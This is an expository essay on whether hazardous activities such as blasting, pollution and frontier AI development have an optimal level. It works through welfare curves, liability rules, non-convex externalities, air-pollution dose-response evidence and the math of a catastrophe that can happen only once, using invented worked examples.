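# Does a Hazardous Activity Have an Optimal Level? Concave Benefits, Convex Risks and Frontier AI

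## What does it mean for a hazardous activity to have a best level?

Blasting rock for foundations, trucking explosives, running a chemical plant and driving a car all bring benefits but put other people at risk. A common argument holds that such an activity has a best level, somewhere between none at all and as much as possible. People put the activity to its most valuable uses first, so each further unit adds less benefit than the one before, while adding more risk. At first each unit adds more benefit than risk, but eventually this reverses, and the best level is the point where it does. People now apply the same reasoning to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building stronger ones.

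Suppose a construction firm uses explosives to clear sites in a town. In this example, whose figures are invented, the first blast of the year saves $100,000 over digging by machine, after the cost of ordinary precautions. Each further blast saves $10,000 less than the last, because the firm starts with the hardest rock. The first blast also has a 1 percent chance of doing $500,000 of damage to the neighbours, an expected harm of $5,000. Each further blast adds $5,000 more expected harm than the last, because the firm works closer and closer to houses whose walls the earlier blasts have weakened. The seventh blast therefore saves $40,000 and adds $35,000 of expected harm, while the eighth would save $30,000 and add $40,000, so the best number of blasts is seven.

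In general terms, the activity level x is how much of the activity people do, in this case the number of blasts a year. B(x) stands for the total benefit at that level and D(x) for the total expected harm, and both cover everybody the activity touches. Welfare is the difference:

W(x) = B(x) − D(x)

The best level is the x at which W is highest. Marginal benefit is what one more unit adds to B, and marginal harm is what it adds to D. On smooth curves, these are the slopes B′(x) and D′(x). Each further unit adds less than the last on a concave curve and more than the last on a convex one. Mathematicians count a straight line, the borderline case, as both.

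Seven blasts is an interior optimum, a best level strictly between zero and the most that is possible. Small changes to the story produce a corner optimum, a best level at one end of the range. If the town has only five sites to clear, the firm should clear all five, since the fifth blast still saves $60,000 against $25,000 of expected harm. If the first blast carried $120,000 of expected harm and later ones carried more, the best number would be zero. In the original story W is single-peaked, meaning that it rises to one maximum, here $350,000 at seven blasts, and then falls. Being single-peaked is a weaker property than concavity, since a curve can have one peak and still be convex on parts of its slopes.

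### Care and activity level in accident law

A firm that pays for none of the damage has no reason to stop at seven blasts. It goes on to the tenth, which still saves it $10,000, and welfare drops to $275,000. Economists worked out this problem while studying accident law. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) separated two things that affect how much harm people do. Care is how safely they carry out each unit of the activity, and the activity level is how much of it they do. A blasting firm takes care by training its crew, putting up barriers and warning the neighbours, and its activity level is the number of blasts. Any harm curve D(x) therefore assumes some level of care. If better barriers cost nothing and halved the harm from every blast in the example above, the best number would rise from seven to eight.

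The two main liability rules affect the activity level very differently. Under negligence, someone who causes an accident pays only if he took less than due care, a standard that courts set. Under strict liability, he pays whenever his activity causes harm, however careful he was. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a driver who spends $50 a trip on proper care but still imposes $70 of expected harm on other people. Each trip costs society $120, so he should make it only if it is worth more than that to him. Under negligence, a careful driver never pays the $70, so he will make every trip worth more than $50 to him, including trips worth $60 or $100, which cost society more than they are worth.

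Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, puts the point into one formula. Write x for the activity level, c for spending on care per unit, p(c) for the chance of an accident per unit and L for the loss if one happens. Society wants to maximise

b(x) − x · (c + p(c)L)

where b(x), the injurer's benefit, is concave. Let c* be the level of care that makes c + p(c)L as small as possible. The best activity level is then the one at which b′(x) = c* + p(c*)L, so that the marginal benefit just covers the whole cost of one more unit, harm included. A careful injurer under negligence leaves the harm out and carries on until b′(x) = c*. Because b is concave, its slope falls to that lower figure only at a larger x. He does too much, and the excess matters more the greater the harm that remains after due care. Under strict liability he pays for the harm as well, so his sum is the same as society's,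 and he gets both care and activity level right.

Only the benefit curve bends in this model. Expected harm is proportional to the level of activity, so twice the driving means twice the expected accidents. In the 1980 article, Shavell called this the natural assumption in many cases, since raising the activity level often means repeating the same act, and added that a more general harm function would not change the character of his results. The claim that risks steepen is therefore an additional assumption, which anyone applying the argument to a new activity has to justify.

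Courts could in principle make the activity level part of due care, but they would then have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Shavell doubted that they know enough to do so. The same problem affects anything else that courts leave out of the standard. In his example, a firm will invest too little in research into safety technology if courts never examine that research. As a second-best remedy, courts can partly compensate by demanding more care than would otherwise be efficient, which lowers the harm per unit of activity and makes the activity less attractive.

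This became an argument for strict liability where an activity stays dangerous even when people take care. American courts already applied strict liability to a few such activities, including blasting. Shavell suggested that they did so because these activities stand out and put real risk on other people, while the victims are only going about their normal lives, so there is little to gain from changing what the victims do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) examines a case in which Judge Richard Posner spelled out the same logic. In January 1979 a rail car leaked a toxic chemical in a yard near Chicago, and the railroad that owned the yard sued the chemical's manufacturer for nearly $1 million in clean-up costs. Posner refused to apply strict liability, because a well-maintained car would hardly ever leak and negligence liability could deal with careless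 maintenance. But where care cannot prevent the accidents, he wrote, strict liability gives people a reason to try relocating, changing or "reducing (perhaps to the vanishing point) the activity", where the vanishing point corresponds to a corner optimum at zero.

Sykes objects that this considers only the injurer's incentives. If a rancher must pay for every crop his cattle trample, the farmer next door has no reason to plant somewhere else. Shavell proved a general version of this problem in 1980. When the activity levels of injurers and victims both matter, no liability rule based on losses and care can make both levels optimal, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. In 2018 Shavell answered that people who risk death or serious injury have enough reason to avoid the danger, whatever compensation they would receive. The objection also seems weak for a large AI accident, because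 the potential victims would be nearly everyone and they couldn't avoid the risk by moving away.

Several writers have applied the doctrine to AI. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to setting off dynamite or keeping a tiger. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes strict liability as the default for building and running AI systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, on the ground that this is abnormally dangerous. Whether American courts would agree is uncertain. Under the current Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that courts often follow, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Shavell notes that an activity carried out by a single company can still count as common if it is pervasive in the community, as gas pipelines are. Only a handful of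 firms build frontier AI, but a great many people use it, so a court might well call it common. Shavell thinks it is a mistake to require that the activity be uncommon, since one firm's blasting is no less dangerous when other firms also blast.

A more serious worry is whether strict liability would bring AI to the right level. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict liability for AI developers, modeled on nuclear power, but with a cap, partly because very high liability (it mentions $200 billion) would probably reduce activity without increasing care. In Shavell's model, reducing activity is desirable when the level is too high, and is a loss only if the level is already at or below the best one. That could happen with AI, because the model assumes the injurer collects the whole benefit b(x), and AI may do a good deal for people who never pay the developer.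 A developer who bears all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will stop below the best level. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this argument furthest. It treats AI as a platform that most other activity will depend on, and likens charging developers for every misuse by their users to charging them for the ills of civilization as a whole. The comparison is a weaker objection to liability for accidents in which no user did anything wrong.

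Liability also works through money paid after the harm, which limits what it can do about the worst cases. Shavell says that one of the conclusions in his 1980 article holds only for risks that money damages can compensate, and in his later survey he treats injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they do as a separate problem. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. Governments can also act on the activity level directly, by taxing the activity, which Shavell mentions, or by capping or forbidding it.

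### Hazard rates and probabilities

A town can have many blasting accidents and add up the damage. An existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of the future's value, can happen only once, so its expected harm depends on the probability that it happens at all. That probability comes from a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time (or of activity) that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the hazard rates over the whole activity is the cumulative hazard, H. In each short interval the chance of having come through so far shrinks by the hazard rate times the length of the interval. Over the whole activity it shrinks to e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is

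P = 1 − e^(−H)

At a risk of 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe P is about 11 percent. P is slightly less than H because each month's risk matters only if no catastrophe has already happened. The gap widens as H grows. Over ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent. A year at 1 percent a month and three months at 4 percent a month have the same H, and therefore the same P. If a catastrophe causes a loss L, the expected loss at activity level x is D(x) = L · (1 − e^(−H(x))), where H(x) is the cumulative hazard at that level.

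### What x can measure for frontier AI

The number of blasts is an obvious choice of x, but frontier AI has no such obvious unit. People who argue about its best level mean at least four different quantities.

One measure of the level is years of use, or how long society runs AI systems of a given kind, with benefits and hazard building up each year. Another is the capability reached, or how strong the strongest systems become. *Keep the Future Human* uses a similar measure when it sorts systems by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have in strong form, and it proposes heavier duties for systems strong in two than for systems strong in one. The level can also be the speed of advance, which is how much capability grows per year, or the date of launch, which is how long society waits before it starts up a particular system. Launch dates reverse the trade-off,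 because a larger x means a longer wait, so society gains safety and gives up the benefit it could have had sooner.

The effect of a policy depends on which quantity x represents. A limit caps the level or speed of development, a pause stops it for a time, and a halt stops it with no date for resuming. The table defines these three terms for each reading of x.

| x measures | Limit | Pause | Halt |
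|---|---|---|---|
| Years of use | Operators may run the systems for a fixed number of years | Operators switch the systems off for a time, then resume | Operators switch them off with no date for return |
| Capability reached | Developers may go up to a stated ceiling | Capability stays where it is for a time | Capability stays where it is, with no date for going higher |
| Speed of advance | Capability may grow only so much per year | Speed drops to zero for a time | Speed drops to zero with no end date |
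| Date of launch | Nobody may launch before a stated date | The launch moves back by the length of the pause | The launch has no date |

The best level can differ from one row to the next. With a cap on speed, the world may still reach the same capability ten years later, and a ceiling on capability doesn't limit how long people use the systems below it. A pause in training delays the next system, but existing systems keep running, with whatever hazard they carry. So someone can consistently believe that developers should advance slowly but without a limit on capability, while someone else can want people to keep using today's systems permanently and developers to build nothing stronger.

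## When do concave benefits and convex risks give an interior optimum, and what breaks the result?

The best number of blasts in the town was seven, but it fell to five when the firm ran out of sites and to zero when the first blast became dangerous enough. In both cases, the benefits were still concave and the risks still convex. So the shape of the curves doesn't by itself determine whether the best level lies between the extremes. We can find what else matters with a small algebraic example.

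Suppose a chemical works on a river makes x tons of its product a day and has room to make at most six. In thousands of dollars a day, with invented figures, the benefit is B(x) = 12x − x² and the expected harm to people downstream is D(x) = 2x². Marginal benefit is 12 − 2x, which starts at 12 and falls to zero at six tons. Marginal harm is 4x, which starts at zero and rises to 24. The two are equal at x = 2, where each is 8. Welfare is

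W(x) = 12x − 3x²

and at two tons it comes to 12, compared with 9 at either one ton or three.

### The theorem and its end conditions

A straight line between two points on a concave curve never passes above the curve, and a straight line between two points on a convex curve never passes below it. Take any two activity levels x and y, and a fraction t between 0 and 1. The level tx + (1 − t)y lies between them. If B is concave and D is convex, then

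B(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ tB(x) + (1 − t)B(y)

D(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ tD(x) + (1 − t)D(y)

Subtracting the line for D from the line for B gives

W(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ tW(x) + (1 − t)W(y)

so W is concave as well. For smooth curves, calculus gives the same answer in one step. W″(x) = B″(x) − D″(x), which is a number that is never positive minus a number that is never negative. In the example it is −2 − 4 = −6.

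The slope of a smooth concave curve never increases. Once W starts to fall it cannot rise again, so it cannot have two separate peaks. It could have a flat top, but if either B or D bends at every point, as both do here, there is exactly one best level. To find that level, we let M be the highest possible level and look at the slopes at the two ends of the range.

- If B′(0) > D′(0) and B′(M) < D′(M), then W rises at the start and falls at the end. A little of the activity beats none, slightly less than the maximum beats the maximum, and the best level is strictly in between.
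- If B′(0) ≤ D′(0), then W starts out flat or falling and never rises afterwards. The best level is zero.
- If B′(M) ≥ D′(M), then W has been rising all the way to the end of the range. The best level is M.

The chemical works has an interior optimum because marginal benefit exceeds marginal harm at zero tons (12 against 0) and falls short of it at six (0 against 24). Concavity and convexity describe how the slopes change along the range, but these end conditions depend on how large the slopes are. Tapering benefits and steepening risks are therefore not enough on their own to establish an interior optimum.

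The missing step can change the answer. Suppose the works also gives off fumes that do $14,000 of harm for every ton it makes. Harm becomes 14x + 2x², which is as convex as before, but welfare is now −2x − 3x², which is negative at every positive level. A ban is then the right policy, even though benefits taper and risks steepen, because the first ton does more harm than good. If the fumes did only $6,000 of harm per ton, the best level would be one ton, with a welfare of $3,000.

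The same reasoning applies at the upper end. If there were no fumes and the works had room for only one ton a day, it should make that ton, because marginal benefit there is still 10 and marginal harm only 4. An argument that the best level of something is below the maximum needs evidence about what happens near the maximum, and that evidence may not exist if people cannot yet get close to that level.

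### Harm that comes with any positive level

Some harm comes from doing an activity at all and hardly depends on how much people do. Suppose that any trace of the chemical closes a fishery worth 15. Harm is 15 + 2x² for every positive x, and zero when x is zero. At two tons, the benefit is 20 and the harm is 23, so welfare is −3. No other positive level does better, so the optimal level is zero.

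Above zero, however, marginal benefit is still 12 − 2x and marginal harm is still 4x, so they still meet at two tons. A regulator who checks whether one more ton or one less would help will settle on two tons and never discover that closing the works would be better. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the jump at zero stops D from being convex. Harm at one ton is 17, but convexity would allow at most 11.5, which is halfway between the harm at zero and the harm at two. The lump changes the best level only if it is larger than the welfare the activity would otherwise produce, which here is 12.

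A tax on each ton has the same problem. If the government charges $8,000 a ton, the marginal harm at two tons, the works makes two tons and keeps a profit of $4,000, while society loses $3,000. Strict liability does better here because it charges for total harm. The works would owe $23,000 against a benefit of $20,000, so it would shut.

### Why the unit of x does not matter, and why curvature does

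Whether a curve is concave or convex depends on how people measure the activity. Suppose the river authority records x tons as z = x², so that two tons count as 4 and three tons as 9. Since x is √z, benefit becomes 12√z − z and harm becomes 2z, which is linear rather than convex. But welfare is 12√z − 3z, which still peaks at two tons (z = 4) with a value of 12.

A more extreme unit, z = x⁴, turns harm into 2√z, which rises more and more slowly as z increases. Welfare now becomes convex beyond the equivalent of three tons, but it still rises to a single peak at z = 16, which is again two tons, and falls after that.

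A new unit stretches some parts of the horizontal axis and squeezes others, but it keeps the levels in the same order and leaves the value of W at each level unchanged. So the same level is still best, and a curve with one peak still has one peak, although its curvature can change. The argument for a best level therefore needs W to be single-peaked, and concavity is just a convenient way to ensure this.

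We can also state the condition without any unit. As long as benefit is still rising, marginal harm divided by marginal benefit is the harm that people accept for each extra unit of benefit. In the example, this ratio is 0.4 at one ton, 1 at two tons and 2 at three tons, whether the authority records activity as x, x² or x⁴. If the ratio starts below 1 and crosses 1 exactly once, W has one interior peak.

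A good deal of the apparent disagreement about whether frontier AI's risks are convex, and some of the apparent agreement, comes from using different units. Two people with identical beliefs can draw risk curves that bend in opposite directions if one plots risk against computing power and the other plots it against the logarithm of computing power. "The risks are convex" is therefore a claim about the world only once the unit is named, and even then we need a benefit curve in the same unit to tell whether there is an interior optimum.

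The ratio also shows that harm can flatten in the original unit without breaking the result. Suppose the chemical works keeps its old benefit curve, 12x − x², but harm is 6x − x²/4, so that each ton does slightly less damage than the one before. Welfare is then 6x − 0.75x², which reaches its peak of 12 at four tons. The result holds because benefits flatten faster than harm, and it can fail when harm flattens faster.

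### When harm levels off

Now put a larger works, able to make 30 tons a day, upstream of a brewery that earns 100. The benefit of the works is 40x − x², which is highest at 20 tons, and its harm is 100(1 − e^(−x/2)). The first tons do most of the damage. After that the brewery has little left to lose, and total harm approaches 100 without ever passing it. Welfare is

W(x) = 40x − x² − 100(1 − e^(−x/2))

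At zero, marginal benefit is 40 and marginal harm is 50, so W falls at first. It reaches its lowest point near half a ton, rises back above zero at a little over one ton, and peaks at about 300 near 20 tons. If the brewery earns 500 instead, all else equal, W still has a local peak near 20 tons, but it is about −100 there, so zero is best.

| Tons a day | Benefit | Welfare if the most harm possible is 100 | Welfare if it is 500 |
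|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −2 | −91 |
| 5 | 175 | 83 | −284 |
| 10 | 300 | 201 | −197 |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| 30 | 300 | 200 | −200 |

A regulator who looks only at the margin can get both cases wrong, depending on where he starts. If the brewery is worth 100 and no works has been built, he sees that a small works would do more harm than good and forbids it, at a cost of 300. If the brewery is worth 500 and a works already makes 20 tons, he sees that cutting one ton would save the brewery almost nothing and leaves the works alone, at a cost of 100. To get either case right, he has to compare the totals at the two peaks. The chance of a catastrophe that can happen only once levels off in the same way as the harm to the brewery, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

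Taxing marginal harm does not solve the problem. When the brewery is worth 100, three different tax rates satisfy the textbook rule, since each equals the marginal harm at the output it produces, but only one leads to the best outcome. At $50,000 a ton the works makes nothing, because even its first ton is worth only $40,000. At about $39,000 a ton it makes half a ton, which is close to the worst level below one ton. At about $2 a ton it makes 20 tons. If the brewery is worth 500, the tax at 20 tons is still only about $11 a ton, and the works keeps producing.

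### How pollution produces several peaks

Economists came to these cases in the 1960s and 1970s through the theory of externalities, the effects that one party's activity has on others outside any market. Starrett (1972) gave a reason to expect harm to level off. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, describes Starrett's example, in which a firm's maximum output falls as more pollution reaches it. The firm can always shut down, so its output never falls below zero, and the harm must level off at some point. If harm were convex at every level of pollution, each further unit would destroy at least as much as the last, and total harm would eventually exceed everything the victim has.

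Starrett's argument applies to any victims with a limited amount to lose, provided the activity can go far enough. In the brewery example harm flattens from the start, but in other cases it may steepen over most of the activity's range and then stop rising, or the range may end before the victims have lost everything.

Baumol and Bradford (1972) found that if one industry does enough harm to another, the economy's set of possible outputs can become non-convex, meaning that a mixture of two possible outputs may be impossible to produce. Smoke, for example, does damage only where there is both a factory to produce it and a laundry for it to dirty. An economy with only factories or only laundries loses nothing this way, so the smoke reduces output only when the economy has both.

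Suppose a town has 100 workers, each of whom can produce $100 a day in either a factory or a laundry, but each factory worker's smoke reduces each laundry worker's output by 50 cents a day. If all 100 work in one industry, the town produces $10,000. With 50 in each, the factory produces $5,000 and the laundry produces 50 × $75 = $3,750, for a total of $8,750, the lowest of any split. Yet this split passes the marginal test. One more factory worker would cost 50 laundry workers 50 cents each, so the correct tax is $25 per factory worker. A factory worker's output is then worth $75 after tax, the same as a laundry worker's, so nobody has a reason to move.

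Murty credits Baumol and Bradford with the general version of this result. An economy that taxes harm at its marginal rate can satisfy the first-order conditions for a best outcome, meaning that no direction slopes upward, and still fail the second-order conditions that distinguish a peak from a valley. The town is especially vulnerable because it has constant returns, with the hundredth laundry worker as productive as the first. Baumol and Oates (2012), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, note that in such a system any harm, however minor, can create a non-convexity. If the smoke cost each laundry worker a tenth of a cent, the even split would still be the worst one, though by a trivial amount. Where returns diminish, the tapering of benefits outweighs small harms, and only strong harms produce several peaks. Baumol and Oates add that no tax can remove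 the extra peaks, since taxes change what people choose but not what is technically possible.

### Do the extra peaks come from the harm or from the rules?

Starrett's main concern was whether a market could deal with pollution. Suppose the law lets the brewery sell the works the right to pollute. No price then balances supply and demand. At any positive price, the brewery does best to shut down and sell an unlimited number of rights, because more pollution cannot hurt a closed brewery, but the works will buy only a limited number. At a price of zero or less, the works wants more rights than the brewery is willing to give it.

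Later writers objected that this failure comes from how Starrett set up the rights, not from harmful activities as such. Murty reports that Boyd and Conley (1997) argued that nothing real resembles an unlimited right to pollute, because land, water and air can absorb only so much waste. They treated that capacity as a resource of fixed size, divided it among the people concerned and let them trade it. With the size fixed, the non-convexity is no longer built into the model, and they proved that trade leads to efficient outcomes. Mallory (1988), in *La pollution est non convexe* ("Pollution Is Non-Convex"), reports two related replies. Burrows (1986) limits the rights victims can sell to the initial amount of pollution, and Cooter (1980) observed that the common law already implicitly imposes such a limit.

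Murty concludes that Boyd and Conley's argument holds for resources that nobody can produce, such as clean water or land, but that Starrett's problem remains for by-products that firms can go on adding to, such as greenhouse gas emissions. Mallory worries that, in practice, freezing pollution at its existing level can shut out new firms, especially those with new technologies and new pollutants.

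The objection succeeds against the claim that no market in pollution rights can have an equilibrium, but it is much weaker against the claim that welfare can have more than one peak. A limit on the number of rights stops the brewery from selling infinitely many. But if the brewery closes at a certain level of pollution, and the river can get dirtier than that, further pollution does the brewery no more harm. Welfare can then have one peak with the brewery open and another with it closed, whoever owns the rights. Boyd and Conley's proof covers convex economies, so it doesn't apply to such a brewery.

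Mallory quotes Burrows as doubting that external costs generally produce non-convexities that matter, and as adding that even a local peak may be a large improvement on having no policy. Mallory disagrees because of how people use water. Drinking, fishing and food processing each have their own limit for each contaminant, and once the water passes a limit, that use stops. Marginal harm therefore spikes at every limit and drops again beyond it. In his illustrative diagram, a regulator who starts from uncontrolled pollution and tightens the rules step by step never reaches the best level, because the first steps cost money without restoring any of the lost uses.

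Mallory's real case is a toxic waste dump at Ville Mercier, near Montreal. In the 1960s its operators dug lagoons for liquid waste in sandy soil amid rich farmland, and the lagoons drained almost as fast as they filled. An incinerator replaced them in 1972, but by then highly toxic liquids had soaked into the ground. In 1982 the Quebec environment ministry banned a very large cannery and many farms in six municipalities from drawing groundwater. Once contamination reached a certain level, they all suddenly had to find another, probably much more expensive, water supply. This is good evidence that such thresholds exist, but Mallory gives no cost or damage figures for the site, so the case doesn't establish that gradual tightening would have missed the best level there.

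Mallory recommends first making a rough comparison of total costs and total benefits, using the known limits as candidate levels, and adjusting step by step only after that comparison has found the right region. He admits that the damage curve is hard to estimate and that even its order of magnitude is uncertain. He discusses an alternative from Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*. They thought that regulators could rarely measure marginal damage at all, and proposed that governments set somewhat arbitrary standards of environmental quality and then use prices to reach them. This approach gives up on finding the best level, but it protects a government from following marginal signals to the wrong peak if the standard lies in the right region.

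### Dose and response in air pollution

The best evidence on the actual shape of a harm curve probably comes from fine particles in the air, known as PM2.5 because they are less than 2.5 micrometres across. Here x is the concentration that people breathe, in micrograms per cubic metre, and D is the number of deaths. Epidemiologists follow large groups of people for years, compare death rates between places with cleaner and dirtier air, and fit a curve. If each extra microgram adds less risk than the one before, they call the curve supralinear, meaning concave.

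Goodkind, Coggins and Marshall (2014), in *A Spatial Model of Air Pollution*, used two curves from a 2009 study by Krewski and colleagues, which drew on the American Cancer Society's long-running data on adult deaths. One curve is nearly straight over the usual range, and any increase of 10 micrograms raises the death rate by 6.0 percent. The other uses the logarithm of the concentration, so going from 5 to 15 micrograms raises the death rate by 9.5 percent, while going from 10 to 20 raises it by only 5.9 percent. On this curve, a cut from 10 to 5 micrograms lowers the death rate by the same percentage as a cut from 20 to 10. Krewski and colleagues found that the logarithmic curve predicted differences in survival between metropolitan areas slightly better for almost every cause of death, but the advantage is too small to settle which curve to use.

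Other studies also disagree about the shape of the curve. *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality*, a review that updates the evidence behind the World Health Organization's air quality guidelines, includes 33 studies that examined it for one or more particle sizes. For PM2.5 and deaths from all causes, large European and Canadian studies found that the curve flattens, as did a study in China, where the slope was steeper below 60 micrograms. Six studies, from Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, found no sign of a bend. By contrast, a study of Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, found lower relative risks below about 10 micrograms and the steepest slopes in the middle of the range.

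The shape of the harm curve may also depend on the disease. *Lung Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease Mortality Associated with Ambient Air Pollution* covers a much wider range of doses by including cigarette smoke. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease rise steeply at low exposure and then level off, while deaths from lung cancer rise in nearly a straight line. The shape of the total harm curve for the same particles therefore depends on how much each disease contributes.

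Some of the flattening could be a statistical artefact. In *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity in the concentration-response relationship*, Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2024) simulated populations in which the true curve was a straight line, then analysed the data as an epidemiologist would. Errors in measuring exposure, among other things, could make the straight line look supralinear. Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith work for NERA, an economic consulting firm. Their simulations show that the error is possible, but not that the European and Canadian studies made it. The warning is still fair, because a wrong choice of formula changes the slope most at low concentrations, the most important part of the curve for policy.

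Researchers have sometimes had to assume the shape of the risk curve at very high concentrations because they had no data. *A class of non-linear exposure-response models suitable for health impact assessment* describes an early estimate of the global burden of disease in which risk rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 30 micrograms, the highest level that any long-term study had observed, and stayed flat above that. The researchers feared that extending the line to the world's most polluted cities would give unreasonably large numbers of deaths. Taken literally, their curve implies that a city at 60 micrograms would save nobody by cleaning its air to 40 but would save many people by cleaning it to 10, so an official who judged each small step by its own results would never begin.

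*Potential health benefits of eliminating traffic emissions in urban areas* shows a weaker version of the same effect. The estimated percentage fall in deaths from removing all traffic emissions grows with a city's overall pollution up to 30 or 40 micrograms, then flattens, especially for heart disease. The flattening follows from the exposure curves the study uses as inputs, so it isn't independent evidence of their shape. Still, it illustrates how a large but partial clean-up can look less worthwhile in a very polluted city than it would as one stage of a complete clean-up.

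Goodkind and colleagues tested how a flattening harm curve changes the best level of pollution. Their model divides an imaginary region, with a population patterned on part of the American Midwest, into 600 squares that pollute themselves and one another, and it runs 1,000 times with different clean-up costs. With a logarithmic curve, the best policy has lower emissions and cleaner air than with a nearly straight one, because the last few micrograms to be removed do so much of the harm. Clean-up at one source also makes clean-up at its neighbours more valuable, whereas with the nearly straight curve, it makes neighbouring clean-up slightly less valuable. The researchers recognised that a flattening curve could in principle break the usual conditions for an optimum, but they judged the danger very small in their model because the cost of removing each further ton climbs faster than the benefit.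 The chemical works kept its interior optimum for the same reason when its harm curve flattened slightly.

In *Optimal Point Source Abatement Technology Adoption*, Goodkind, Coggins and colleagues (2025) replaced the imaginary region with 36,397 real American power plants, factories and other fixed sources. They used official estimates of what each available control would cost to find the controls with the largest net benefit at each source, and repeated the calculation for a wide range of values for a human life and for the effect of particles on mortality. Over the middle half of that range, the best policy removes 32 to 46 percent of the damage with the nearly straight curve and 44 to 53 percent with the logarithmic one. The shape of the curve makes a fairly small difference at today's concentrations, but a much larger one if the surrounding air becomes cleaner, because people's exposure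 then falls to the steep part of the logarithmic curve.

In both studies, an interior optimum survives a harm curve that flattens, but neither study could easily have found an optimum at zero emissions. The 2014 model assumes that the cost of removing another ton rises without limit as a source approaches zero emissions, which rules out an optimum there. The 2025 study considers only equipment that owners can fit to existing plants, not closing a plant. To find out whether a particular coal plant should run at all, one would have to compare the whole value of its electricity, less the cost of replacing it, with all the deaths the plant causes.

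## Does the result survive when the catastrophe can happen only once?

Suppose each unit of an activity carries the same hazard rate, δ. The cumulative hazard is then δx, and the probability of an existential catastrophe is

P(x) = 1 − e^(−δx)

With δ at 0.1, the first unit adds 9.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, the eleventh adds 3.5 points and the thirty-first about half a point. The additions shrink because the catastrophe is increasingly likely to have happened already, with a 95 percent chance of that before the thirty-first unit. Anyone still alive to carry out that unit faces the same danger as at the first.

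So even in this simplest case, the probability of catastrophe is concave in x, and risk is not convex if it means that probability. A rising hazard rate only delays the flattening. If the cumulative hazard is 0.025x², the probability curve steepens until x is about 4.5, where the probability is 39 percent, and flattens after that.

If harm levels off as the activity increases, welfare can have two peaks, as it did in the brewery example. Whether that happens here depends on what happens to the benefits after the catastrophe.

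### Why survival multiplies value

Suppose islanders live on a volcano and drill wells into it for heat (all figures are invented). The number of wells is x, and V(x) is the value of everything the islanders will have if the volcano stays quiet, including their homes, fields and future as well as the heat. Without wells that value is V₀, and each well adds 1, so V(x) = V₀ + x. But drilling can set off an eruption that kills everybody. The islanders drill the most stable rock first, and the cumulative hazard H(x) is 0.025x².

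An adviser might take V₀ to be 1, count the heat as the benefit and treat an eruption as a fixed loss of 1. Welfare would then be x − P(x), which never stops rising, because every well adds 1 to the benefit while the expected harm can never exceed 1 in total. He would prefer twenty wells to four, although twenty would make an eruption all but certain. His mistake is to credit the islanders with heat that they would not be alive to use. An extinct society keeps none of the benefits, so an eruption destroys all of V(x) and not just V₀. Expected welfare is V(x) − V(x)P(x), which is the same as

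W(x) = e^(−H(x)) V(x)

The first factor is the probability of survival, and the second is the value of survival. At twenty wells, W is about 0.001. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses this form for AI, with x as how long society runs it.

The formula treats the catastrophe as coming before people have enjoyed any of the benefits. If the eruption came after fifty warm winters, those winters would still count, so W would be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

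To find the best level, take the slope of W:

W′(x) = e^(−H(x)) (V′(x) − H′(x)V(x))

One more well adds V′ for the survivors, but it also adds a chance H′ of losing the whole of V. The two balance when

V′/V = H′

The left side is the proportional gain from one more unit, and the right side is the hazard that unit adds. A well that raises the value of everything the islanders have by 5 percent is worth drilling if it adds less than about 0.05 to the cumulative hazard.

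### A single peak, with risk measured as cumulative hazard

Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference:

ln W = ln V − H

If V is positive and concave, then ln V is also concave, because its second derivative, V″/V − (V′/V)², is never positive. If H is convex, −H is concave. The sum of two concave curves is concave, so ln W, which is the sum of ln V and −H, is concave and cannot have two separate peaks. W rises and falls where its logarithm does, so W is single-peaked too. W need not be concave, however, and in the island example it is not, because it flattens out towards zero as the number of wells grows.

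As before, the best level lies strictly between zero and the highest possible level, M, when V′/V is above H′ at zero and below H′ at M. The original intuition therefore holds for a catastrophe that can happen only once, provided that "risk" means cumulative hazard.

The result is stronger than the earlier one in one respect, because it doesn't require the hazard rate to rise. A constant rate makes H a straight line, which counts as convex. If every well added 0.1 to the cumulative hazard and V₀ were 1, the condition would be 1/(1 + x) = 0.1, and the best number of wells would be nine. Benefits don't have to taper either, if the hazard rate rises. If each well made everything about 10 percent more valuable, V would grow exponentially and V′/V would stay at 0.1, but if H′ were 0.05x, the best number would be two.

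If value grows at a constant proportional rate and the hazard rate is also constant, however, the two sides of the condition never cross. The best level is then the maximum possible if the growth rate is higher than the hazard rate, and zero if it is lower. The theorem also doesn't apply if the hazard rate falls as people learn, because H is then no longer convex.

### Why having more to lose lowers the best level

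With the original hazard, 0.025x², the condition for the island is 1/(V₀ + x) = 0.05x, or x(V₀ + x) = 20. The solution is four wells on a poor island, where V₀ is 1, and two on a rich island, where V₀ is 8.

| Wells | Probability of eruption | Welfare, poor island (V₀ = 1) | Welfare, rich island (V₀ = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.95 | 8.78 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 2.71 | 9.05 |
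| 3 | 20% | 3.19 | 8.78 |
| 4 | 33% | 3.35 | 8.04 |
| 6 | 59% | 2.85 | 5.69 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.90 | 1.48 |

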